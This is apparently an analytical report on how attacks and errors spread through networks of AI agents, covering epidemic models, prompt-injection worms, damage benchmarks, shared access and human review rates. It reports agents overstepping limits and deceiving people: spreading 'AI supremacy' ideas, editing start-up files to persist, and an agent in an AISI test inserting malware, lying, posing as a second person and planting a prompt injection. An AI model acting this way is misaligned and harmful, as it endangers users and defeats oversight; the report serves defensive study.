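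Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign for early growth, β × ρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which agents read which. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone and 2 in a star. In a one-way chain ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth for any value of β. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The formula tests whether spread can sustain itself indefinitely, which isn't necessary for a message to reach every agent in a short chain.

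The opposite problem appeared with a defence that checks each claim in a message and sends contradicted claims back for rewriting. In one star network, the strict version reduced β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents infected at the end fell from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was zero, so the model still predicted slow growth if the conversation had continued. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of poisoned skills that coding agents write for one another to reuse, similarly notes that five rounds can be too few to tell whether an outbreak will die out or take over.

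Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk or a guarantee for deployment. That seems right, given how the threshold handles the chain.

### Mutation and recovery

These calculations start with an agent that is already compromised. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, add an account of how the first failure arises and how failures end. Reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board prompted their work. They divide the process into three parts:

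- **Mutation:** an agent starts behaving unsafely during a legitimate task, without copying another agent. The model's weights stay the same, and only the course of that session changes.
- **Contagion:** another agent receives the unsafe plan and adopts it.
- **Recovery:** the agent corrects itself, or somebody isolates or resets it.

Even rare mutations become likely when agents make enough decisions. If an agent goes wrong on average once in 100,000 decisions, and the company's agents make 200,000 independent decisions a month, the expected number of mutations that month is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

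For agents of one kind, the reproduction number in Wu and colleagues' model is:

R = contacts per hour × hours until recovery × chance that a contact adopts the plan

Suppose an unsafe agent passes work to three others an hour, each of these adopts its plan with probability 0.5, and the company resets unsafe agents after an average of 30 minutes. Then R is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and each mutation leads to an expected total of four unsafe agents. If the average were 40 minutes, R would be 1 and the expected total would be infinite.

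Halving the mutation rate would halve the expected number of unsafe agents if R is below 1. If R is above 1, it would make outbreaks rarer but no smaller. A company that only trains its agents to behave well on ordinary tasks may therefore barely change the size of an outbreak.

Wu and colleagues tested part of this account with 20 scenarios in isolated environments. A model with weakened refusals wrote the start of an unsafe task, stopping just before a harmful action. The researchers then presented this to another model as its own earlier work and told it to continue. In the main comparison of four models, 0–5% of runs caused harm on normal tasks, compared with 40–95% after the unsafe start. GLM-5.3 caused harm in none of its normal runs, in 20% when asked directly for the harmful action, and in 55% when continuing the unsafe work.

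This supports the idea that agents which rarely start unsafe behaviour may readily continue it. It doesn't provide a value for R, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how often agents would meet such material in practice, whether they would pass it on, or how soon they would recover. Each figure also comes from one run of each scenario. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero harmful runs out of 20 could be consistent with a true rate as high as 13.9%.

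Recovery is particularly easy to overstate. When the researchers gave one DeepSeek model only part of the unsafe work, it caused no harm in 60 runs. But 22 runs timed out, the other 38 ended unresolved, and the model did not safely complete the task in any of them. Counting these runs as recoveries would have made R too low.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of these calculations treat the rates as fixed, and the results can depend heavily on one assumed rate. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, projects a reproduction number of 21 to 32 for a uniform network in which each agent contacts five others per cycle and people clean up 5% of compromised agents. With the same formula, a 50% clean-up rate would give roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Neither range was observed in a real outbreak.

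Rates also change during an outbreak. If R starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 once a third of the assistants are compromised, because a third of contacts then reach assistants that are already compromised. Xie and colleagues' equation accounts for this with the factor (1 − sᵢ). A branching process leaves it out, so it tends to overestimate large outbreaks in a closed group.

A filter might reduce R to 0.8 for a known message, but an attacker who rewrites the message and raises its success rate by 30% brings R back up to 1.04. The company can also change the success rate by accident, for example by moving all 300 assistants to a new model overnight. Measurements from the old model would then be of little use for predicting the new model's rate.

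Contacts may not be independent either. In Xie and colleagues' equation, an agent that hears a claim from three others, each with a 50% chance of persuading it, adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three repeat the same sentence and the agent either accepts that sentence or doesn't, the probability is 50%. If the agent treats agreement among the three as confirmation, the probability could exceed 87.5%. Testing one message at a time would not distinguish these cases.

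Messages also change. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants that have private memories and no direct contact, but whose users exchange documents. When the assistants had to remember and reproduce the attack themselves, it weakened at every step because they summarised or dropped parts of it. The paper therefore also tests a version that tells each assistant to send its documents through an outside service, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack. In larger simulations, this version reached 60–80% of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight steps. An R measured on the weakening version would not apply to the refreshed one. An attacker can also improve a message between outbreaks, as *Mind Viruses* (2026) did by using language models to evolve ideas that spread.

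Shared memory causes a more basic problem, because a compromised agent can leave a record there that keeps compromising other agents after the company has reset the first one. Suppose an agent compromises an average of 0.5 others before its reset, and its record compromises another 0.1 a day. If the record stays in place for ten days, R is 1.5, but counting only the agents it compromised directly would give 0.5. The reset agent may also read the record and become compromised again. The company would have to count the record as a separate carrier and measure how long it lasts.

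### Limiting contacts and handovers

The formula for expected size can still give an upper bound when rates vary and contacts aren't independent. If each compromised agent will compromise at most r others on average, whatever has happened before, and r is below 1, then the expected total is at most 1/(1 − r). But the company can't easily guarantee such a limit, because it depends on how a model will respond to text that nobody has written yet.

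The company does control how many contacts it allows. Suppose software outside the assistants lets each one pass material to at most three others, and blocks anything that has already been handed over twice. If one assistant is compromised, the total, including the first, can then reach at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, even if every recipient adopts every instruction. The company can calculate this worst-case bound without estimating R.

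To enforce the two-handover limit, the software would have to keep counting handovers even when an assistant copies text into a new document or stores it in memory. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule depends on similarly complete records of where text came from. The limit would also block legitimate work that needs a third handover. It applies separately to each assistant that reads the original document, so if someone sends that document to all staff, the only remaining bound is 300.

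## Controlled experiments with agents

Limiting handovers caps how many assistants an instruction can reach, but it doesn't limit what each compromised assistant does with its tools. Researchers can measure the effects of these actions by giving agents test copies of mailboxes, repositories and other systems, attacking the agents, and recording what changes.

Most tests of this kind count only how many attacks succeed. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this hides too much, because a "success" could be an incorrect draft message or the deletion of a repository's files. It introduces a benchmark called DamageFlow, which measures the damage in four steps:

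1. An agent works in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that contains email, documents, a code repository or a registry of MCP tools.
2. An attack reaches the agent through a prompt injection, a tool with a malicious description, a malicious tool that interferes with a trusted one, or a message from another agent.
3. A program compares the state of the sandbox before and after, and picks out changes that the user did not authorise.
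4. The Blast Radius Score rates those changes on four qualities.

| Part of the score | What it covers | A high rating in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Resource sensitivity | How sensitive the affected data or system is | The bank's confidential reports |
| Action impact | How much the action changes | Deleting the shared module |
| Propagation | How far the effect spreads | A ticket that misleads the coding agent |
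| Recovery cost | How hard it is to undo | An email that customers have already read |

The program ignores the agent's own explanation of what it did, which seems wise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a tool call had done to the files. In one case, an agent installing a tool server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing every server configuration and access token it contained.

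In DamageFlow's pilot of 80 scenarios, two agents each had an attack-success rate of 20%, but one agent's Blast Radius Score was 89 times the other's.

### How much the weights matter

The size of that ratio depends on how a score combines its parts. Suppose the invented company rates each of the four parts from 1 to 3. A wrong draft in the ticket queue gets 1 on every part, and a malicious change to the shared module gets 3 on every part. The second failure scores 81 times as high as the first if the company multiplies the ratings (81 against 1), but only three times as high if it adds them (12 against 4).

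How large a difference a ratio of 89 represents depends on how the score combines its parts. If the score multiplies them, a difference of about 3.1 times in each part can produce that ratio. If it adds them, at least one part must differ by a factor of 89 or more, whatever positive weights are used.

Weights can also change which failure counts as worse. Suppose one agent leaks the customer list, and another publishes a version of the library that crashes on starting, which customers can fix by going back to the previous version:

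| | Leaked customer list | Crashing library |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 |
| Impact | 1 | 3 |
| Propagation | 1 | 3 |
| Recovery cost | 3 | 1 |
| Total, equal weights | 8 | 8 |
| Total, recovery cost counted twice | 11 | 9 |
| Total, propagation counted twice | 9 | 11 |

If one agent does at least as badly as the other on every part of the score, and worse on at least one, it will rank worse under any positive weights. A company that uses such a score should check whether this condition holds before relying on a ranking, and should treat the exact ratio between the agents' scores with more caution than their order.

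A few scenarios could also account for most of the total. If both agents faced 80 attacks, each failed 16 times. An 89-fold difference could arise if every failure by the second agent was 89 times as bad as the first agent's, or if 15 were no worse and one was 1,409 times as bad. A company would probably replace the agent in the first case and remove one tool in the second.

The matching success rates are uncertain too. With 16 successes in 80 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 30%.

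Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, avoids numerical weights by placing each run on a seven-level scale. The level depends on whether the agent's action was reversible, whether it reached another party, and whether it gave the agent more privileges. Using the scale still requires judging which outcomes are worse, but not how many times worse. However, the levels can't sensibly be added up. Ten failures at level 2 don't equal one at level 6 or any other level, so the scale is better for comparing single failures than for totalling many small ones.

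### A runtime that limits the damage

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* also tests BlastGuard, a protective system that sits between the agent and its tools. It applies least privilege to each request and tracks which material came from untrusted sources. Before a tool call changes anything, BlastGuard tries the call without committing it and checks the result against a policy. It issues credentials only for the purpose of that call and keeps a log for reversing changes.

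BlastGuard reduced the unauthorised damage in the pilot while keeping 87.5% of performance on harmless tasks. Losing one task in eight would be a serious drawback for a support agent, but a small one for an agent that publishes software to 200 firms.

The benchmark also estimates how much damage BlastGuard prevented, by scoring the blocked calls as if they had gone through. This helps identify which attacks came closest to causing serious harm. It is less reliable as a forecast, because an agent may try another route if its first call fails or go on to do more if it succeeds.

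### Ideas that pass between agents

DamageFlow includes attacks that one agent relays to another, but it mainly tests what happens at the tools. *Mind Viruses* focuses on transmission between agents. Its experiments use ideas that lead an agent to persuade other agents to adopt and spread them.

The first experiment put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent an idea to spread and allowed it only to send messages. The ideas included a love of whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI. Another model then scored each agent's private memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption.

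Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it completely.

Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. In one version, the first agent could message all the others. In another, it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest. Adoption was much lower in the second version because the idea often failed to get past the colleague.

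The second experiment makes it less clear whether ideas fade with distance, as this result might suggest. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. An agent that had adopted the idea then met new agents, and the researchers followed the idea's spread for up to ten hops. They had selected new messages for surviving two hops, whereas they had selected those in the first experiment for spreading by direct contact.

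In one set of runs, the messages asked agents to take specific actions, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Their success rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The messages in the coding team therefore seem to have spread weakly because nobody had selected them for being passed on. A company shouldn't count on distance alone for protection.

What happened at each meeting depended on where an agent had saved the message:

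| Agent trying to spread the message | Success | Agent did not pass it on | Other agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agents that saved it in their standing instructions (88%) | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agents that saved it in another file (12%) | 17% | 68% | 14% |

After the first hop, the success rate averaged about 50% per meeting, weighted by how common the two kinds of later agent were. The reproduction number would therefore exceed 1 if each infected agent met more than two new ones before somebody reset it. If each met only one, the chance of an unbroken chain of ten hops would be about 1 in 1,000. If each met three, the expected number of newly infected agents at the tenth hop would be about 58. The experiment could not show chains dying out, because the researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop and divided them among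 the agents that were still infected.

Broader ideas often changed as they spread. For example, an idea about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the custom of treating other agents as real and asking them to do the same. It still spread just as well. A filter for the original idea would miss the later version, although that version might do less harm.

The results varied with the model and the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted the requests for specific actions, but GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to them as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance in one test is therefore weak evidence about its resistance in another. Agents that had tasks to do spread the messages less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot.

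Adopting an idea also didn't always lead to serious actions. In 1 of 20 trials with the coding team, agents that had adopted AI supremacy sent requests to the settings service of the cloud machine they were running on. They more often changed start-up files so that the idea would persist. Agents discussed converting or excluding colleagues who had not adopted the idea, including in exchanges that the first agent took no part in.

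### Errors in teams of agents

Harm in a group of agents can start with one agent's mistake as well as with an attack. The other agents may repeat the mistake or correct it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting items in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

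This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Four of the benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks per combination, and the other two used 20. Teams and single agents had the same limit on the total text they could read and write, so any benefit had to come from the arrangement, not extra computing.

The study is best known for its finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. It would be easy to read this as 17.2 times as many wrong results, which is not what Kim and colleagues measured. The last column below, calculated from their average completion rates, gives the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

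| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Reported amplification | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, whose results a program joins without checking | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Central coordinator that checks results | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

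A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a relative failure rate of only 1.87, far below 17. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the averages imply, perhaps because they averaged differently.

Kim and colleagues describe the larger figures as measuring the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimated from the agents' text. This is hard to reconcile with the result for independent teams. Agents in those teams never communicate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in them when they sorted errors by type.

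The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance once the paper's statistical model included the other measures. The paper concluded that coordination overhead explained the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors did. For a company estimating harm, the failure rates are much safer to use than the amplification figure.

Relative failure rates depend heavily on the task. In financial analysis, agents could research different parts of a question separately, and teams with a coordinator had a relative failure rate of 0.57. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before, the rate was 1.66 for teams with a coordinator and 1.92 for independent teams. A single factor for "using several agents" would not have predicted the results in both settings.

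Adding agents may also help less with newer models. Kim and colleagues found that it helped less, and tended to hurt, once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of tasks. Of their findings, this one held up best in their statistical checks. The nine models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would pass that level on more tasks.

A later experiment on team size, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), had teams of agents build web applications and found that text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents. It didn't measure errors, so it doesn't replicate Kim and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that the best team size depended on the model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash doing best with seven.

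### When agents correct one another

The same study gives some of the clearest evidence that groups of agents can reduce errors. In teams where members checked one another's work or a coordinator checked it, the rate of factual errors was 22.7% lower on average than for a single agent, and 31.4% lower in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to check. The rate was 4.6% higher than for a single agent in teams whose members worked independently.

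A coordinator helped most when an agent had forgotten something it needed. The rate of such errors was 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% in independent teams. But more communication could also add errors. Teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator, and they made more numerical mistakes.

Teams with a coordinator made fewer factual errors than single agents but completed almost exactly as many tasks overall. A company might still prefer the teams, because a wrong ticket can reach the coding agent, while an unfinished one does little damage.

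Voting is another way to reduce errors, but Kim and colleagues' independent teams did not use it. If five agents each approve a bad change 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority approves it about 16% of the time. If all five are copies that misread the same sentence in the same way, the majority still approves it 30% of the time. A company that replaced its engineer with five copies of one reviewing agent could easily pay five times as much as it would for one copy and get no extra protection.

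Agents can also stop a harmful message from spreading. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely prevented adoption, and it still worked when the researchers tried to select new messages that could overcome it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message from their instructions. The claim-checking defence that Xie and colleagues tested in *From Spark to Fire* also reduced spread between agents.

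These results suggest that adding an agent can either increase or reduce risk. An assessor would have been wrong to assume that every extra agent added risk in the financial tasks, or that agents caught each other's mistakes in Minecraft.

### From test results to limits

Experiments like these are good for comparing designs. If a company runs the same attacks with and without a coordinator and changes nothing else, it can reasonably attribute any difference in failure rates to the coordinator. The comparison can be useful even if neither rate matches the rate in real use.

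A single run can also prove that a route exists. The trial in which agents contacted the cloud machine's settings service shows that an idea passed between agents can lead to such an action. If the company's permission map had no arrow to that service, one such run would show that the map was wrong. One case in 20 is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

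Failing to find a route proves much less than finding one. *Mind Viruses* reports that its main search method found no message that would spread between agents and make them delete users' files, but a different method did. If the researchers had stopped after the first method, they might have concluded that agents resist this kind of message. They also found no secret-stealing message that would spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knows whether a third method would find one.

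For the same reason, the highest damage score in a test is the worst result among the attacks tried on the systems built for it, so it does not establish the worst case. DamageFlow's 80 scenarios cover email, documents, repositories and tool registries. Versions for calendars, customer records and file systems were planned but not implemented, so an agent with access to customer records could do damage that the pilot could not score.

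*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that spread immediately through a group of agents from those that build up over many turns through memory and tools, while each agent looks harmless on its own. A test that stops after ten turns, or that examines one agent at a time, could miss the second kind.

Agents may also behave better or worse outside the test than in it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an agent that complies under one form of oversight may not comply under different tools, incentives or monitoring, and that experimental failures don't show how common such failures are in deployment. The *Mind Viruses* researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Search methods that had produced successful messages for private conversations produced none that spread well on the copy, partly because unrelated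 posts diluted them. The researchers got moderate spread only by combining a message with ordinary malicious software. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no very successful spread.

Testing on live systems would remove some of this uncertainty, but the test itself can cause harm. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* describes experiments in which engineers deliberately triggered small failures in working software to see how it coped. The experiments were meant for a small percentage of users but reached more of them through cascading failures, so the engineers had to make an emergency stop. They could do so because they controlled the system, whereas the invented company could not recall a library that 200 customers had installed.

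Most agent experiments therefore leave outside parties out or simulate them, although the UK AI Security Institute has also run agents on the live internet. The company could build a sandbox with 200 simulated customers and publish a harmful library to all of them, but the number that installed it would depend on the simulation settings the company had chosen. The company would need evidence about its real customers to learn how many would install the library, how soon they would notice it was harmful and whether they would pass it on.

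## Effects that pass through people

A build server that receives approved code only publishes it. An engineer who reads a ticket could ignore it, forward it to a friend at another firm, phone the customer or propose a fix. The company can list what the engineer's login allows, but not everything the engineer might do with a phone, a company card and colleagues' trust. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, nobody can list everything an agent might do either. But the company can put a gateway between an agent and its tools, and it has no equivalent for a person.

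People's responses also vary. An engineer who has just dealt with a bad release will probably read more carefully for a while. A person can refuse, which closes a route that a permission map shows as open. They can also lend an agent access that the company never gave it.

### Access that staff lend to agents

An employee can lend an AI system their access briefly, by pasting a confidential file into a chat or running a command that an agent suggests. They can also lend it permanently, by creating an agent that runs with their access. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. They report that agents usually run with their creator's access. Many of these creators are employees with no technical background, using tools that require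 little or no programming.

One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, explained how sharing an agent lets people bypass access rules. An employee who is allowed to see patients' records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent.

The same thing could happen in the invented company. Suppose the billing manager builds an agent that answers questions about invoices and runs under the manager's login. The manager shares it with the support team, and somebody connects it to the support agent to save time. A stranger's message to the support agent could now lead to a search of every customer's invoices.

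The company could prevent this by letting a shared agent use only the permissions that both its creator and its current user hold. Muruaga's gateway applies a similar rule when one agent delegates to another. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees also wanted an inventory of agents, with a card for each that lists its owner, its connections and the evidence that it has no more access than it needs. The inventory would include the billing agent, but it would not record when an employee pastes a file into a chat.

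Ten interviews can show that practitioners worry about inherited access, but not how many agents have it or how often it causes harm. Both authors also work for Credo AI, an AI governance company, which gains if other companies take the problem seriously. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, which shows what executives want but is little evidence of whether the blocks work.

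### People an agent can hire

An agent with a budget can also pay strangers to act for it. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs for people and pay them through the site. Mehta and Deshkumar (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026) downloaded its 303 public postings on 20 February and found that 99 (32.7%) had arrived through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some of the jobs were abusive, including creating fraudulent accounts and impersonating someone.

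A posting through a software channel doesn't prove that an agent acted alone, because a person can use the same channel. An agent can also be mistaken for a human customer if it operates a web browser. Workers have even less information, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels.

The postings seem to have led to little work. They offered 12,049 places for workers, but only about 295 appear to have been filled. The data cover one site on one day, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reasonably argues that researchers need to repeat the measurement on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises about how common such hiring is.

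An AI agent's possible effects become much harder to list once it hires even a few people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving cars, moving objects and meeting other people. A worker will only know to refuse a job if they can see what is wrong with it. For example, one worker might photograph an office entrance and another might ask the receptionist when the building closes, and neither would know about the other.

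A spending limit only loosely caps how many workers an agent can hire. With $500, it could hire 20 people at the median price or 500 at the lowest price in the data, $1. The limit doesn't restrict what each person does. The invented company's support agent has no money, so it can't hire anyone unless an employee gives it a card number or agrees to place the job.

### Persuasion in experiments

An agent with no budget might still persuade someone to act. The largest study comparing AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a preprint in June. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people.

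Each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner for up to ten turns, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

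The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and debaters from world championships. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, practised in live conversations, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still more persuasive, even after the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments.

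Coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per reply. These changes also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the groups that made more claims were more persuasive, so the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver.

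The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the results, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.4 pence. The AI's effect was therefore about 2.7 times as large as the fundraisers', and in the revised version it was more than three times as large. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers.

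In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. The changes in attitude had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was human or AI, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. This is less reassuring for a company than for a democracy, because an engineer has to stay persuaded only until they approve an action. If they approve publishing a library in June, doubts in November come too late to prevent its release.

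These figures cannot be converted into the chance that an engineer approves a bad change. The participants were giving away part of a small bonus to a well-known charity, and nobody would blame them for it later. An engineer can test the code and ask a colleague about it, and could be fired for approving a bad change. These differences probably make the engineer harder to persuade. But the engineer also has other changes waiting for review, and may have come to trust the agent after months of working with it.

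The researchers also instructed their models to persuade. Few companies would give a support agent that instruction, but an attacker might do so through prompt injection.

The results weaken any safety argument that relies on trained staff winning a debate with an agent. They also suggest a simple precaution: have agents request approval on a short form, and don't let them discuss the request at length. Nobody appears to have tested this on approvals, and in the experiment the restricted AI still did as well as coached debaters.

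### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an agent tried to persuade real people to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was using agents built on seven models to attempt simulated cyberattacks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

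Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. A company shouldn't use that as a rate for its own agents. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

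In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source network scanner. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had found a web domain in its test environment that matched the developer's email address. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would let it control its target.

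Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to improve his CV, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then posed as an engineer in Germany on a second account, where it agreed with itself and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" his accusation (interview reprinted by Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

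This refusal is evidence that a person can stop an agent that lies and keeps arguing. A permission map would have shown an open route from the agent, through the maintainer, to the program's users. An assessor who assumed that people always give in would have predicted the wrong outcome.

But this is only one refusal, and a maintainer who accepted half of all such requests would still have had an even chance of rejecting this one. We also don't know what the maintainer would have done without Demir, who had no connection to the project and might easily have picked a different project. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

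SC Media reports that the agent also emailed the maintainer and another developer, sometimes with malicious downloads, to try to steal the credentials it needed to accept the change itself. In a second project by the same maintainer, it hid a prompt injection meant for the maintainer's own coding agent. Either attempt could have led to the change being accepted despite the maintainer's refusal. If the invented company relies on its engineer's approval, it also has to protect the engineer's login and any agent that runs under that login.

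### How often reviewers catch errors

Demir had the time and motivation to run suspicious code, but someone who reviews an agent's work all day may have neither. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that automatic checks caught, and sometimes had a silent defect that they missed.

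Participants readily noticed the failures that the checks flagged. They often missed the silent defects, and when they did, they were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Good performance by an agent can make this worse. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed before the experiment described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. If the invented company's engineer does the same, a catch rate measured in the first month will overstate the rate in the sixth.

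A clearer display may not make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large consequences. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The extra confidence could do harm if a company asks for a second review only when the first reviewer feels unsure.

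*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, so the company can't assume their catch rates apply to its own reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring the rate directly by inserting known errors into the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest tracking how many approvals each reviewer handles per hour and how long each approval takes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that tests should measure how performance changes with fatigue and with the number of agents a person supervises.

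Such tests need to be fairly large. If the company planted 100 bad changes and the engineer caught 95, the engineer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. On average, between about 16 and 113 of every 1,000 bad changes would then get through. The result would also apply only to the kinds of error the company had thought to plant.

### A thousand bad proposals

Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 bad changes and the engineer really does catch 95% of them. On average, the engineer will approve 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. If each miss is independent of the others, the number approved will be between 37 and 64 about 95% of the time.

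Reviewers' mistakes tend to have common causes, however. The agent may repeat one flaw in many proposals, with the same plausible explanation each time. If the engineer doesn't recognise the flaw in the first proposal, there is little reason to expect anything different from the fortieth. The average is the same in all three cases below, but the risk of a very bad result is not:

| How the 1,000 bad changes are related | Average approved | Chance that none get through | Chance that 100 or more get through |
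|---|---|---|---|
| Every miss is independent | 50 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 20 different flaws, each repeated 50 times | 50 | 36% | 26% |
| One flaw repeated 1,000 times | 50 | 95% | 5% |

In the last two rows, the engineer either recognises a flaw every time or misses it every time. With a single flaw, the engineer therefore approves none of the changes or all 1,000, never 50. A company that saw one good result might conclude that its engineer never misses anything.

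Even a weak connection between mistakes matters when there are many of them. If ρ is the correlation between any two misses, n is the number of bad changes and p is the chance of missing one, then the standard deviation of the total is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

With no correlation, this is about 7. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 49, almost as large as the average itself.

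The 95% may also be an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that in the company's measurement the engineer caught 99% of 900 visible failures and 59% of 100 silent defects, for a total of 891 + 59 = 950 out of 1,000. An attacker who knew this would send only silent defects, and on average 410 out of 1,000 would get through instead of 50.

As with voting among agents, a second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second engineer catches 95% of what the first one missed, the average falls from 50 to 2.5. If both rely on the agent's explanation and the second catches only half of what the first missed, the average falls only to 25.

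A single bad change to the invented company's shared module can reach all 200 customers, so the number of approvals isn't the best measure of harm. If misses are independent, 14 bad proposals are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one gets through.

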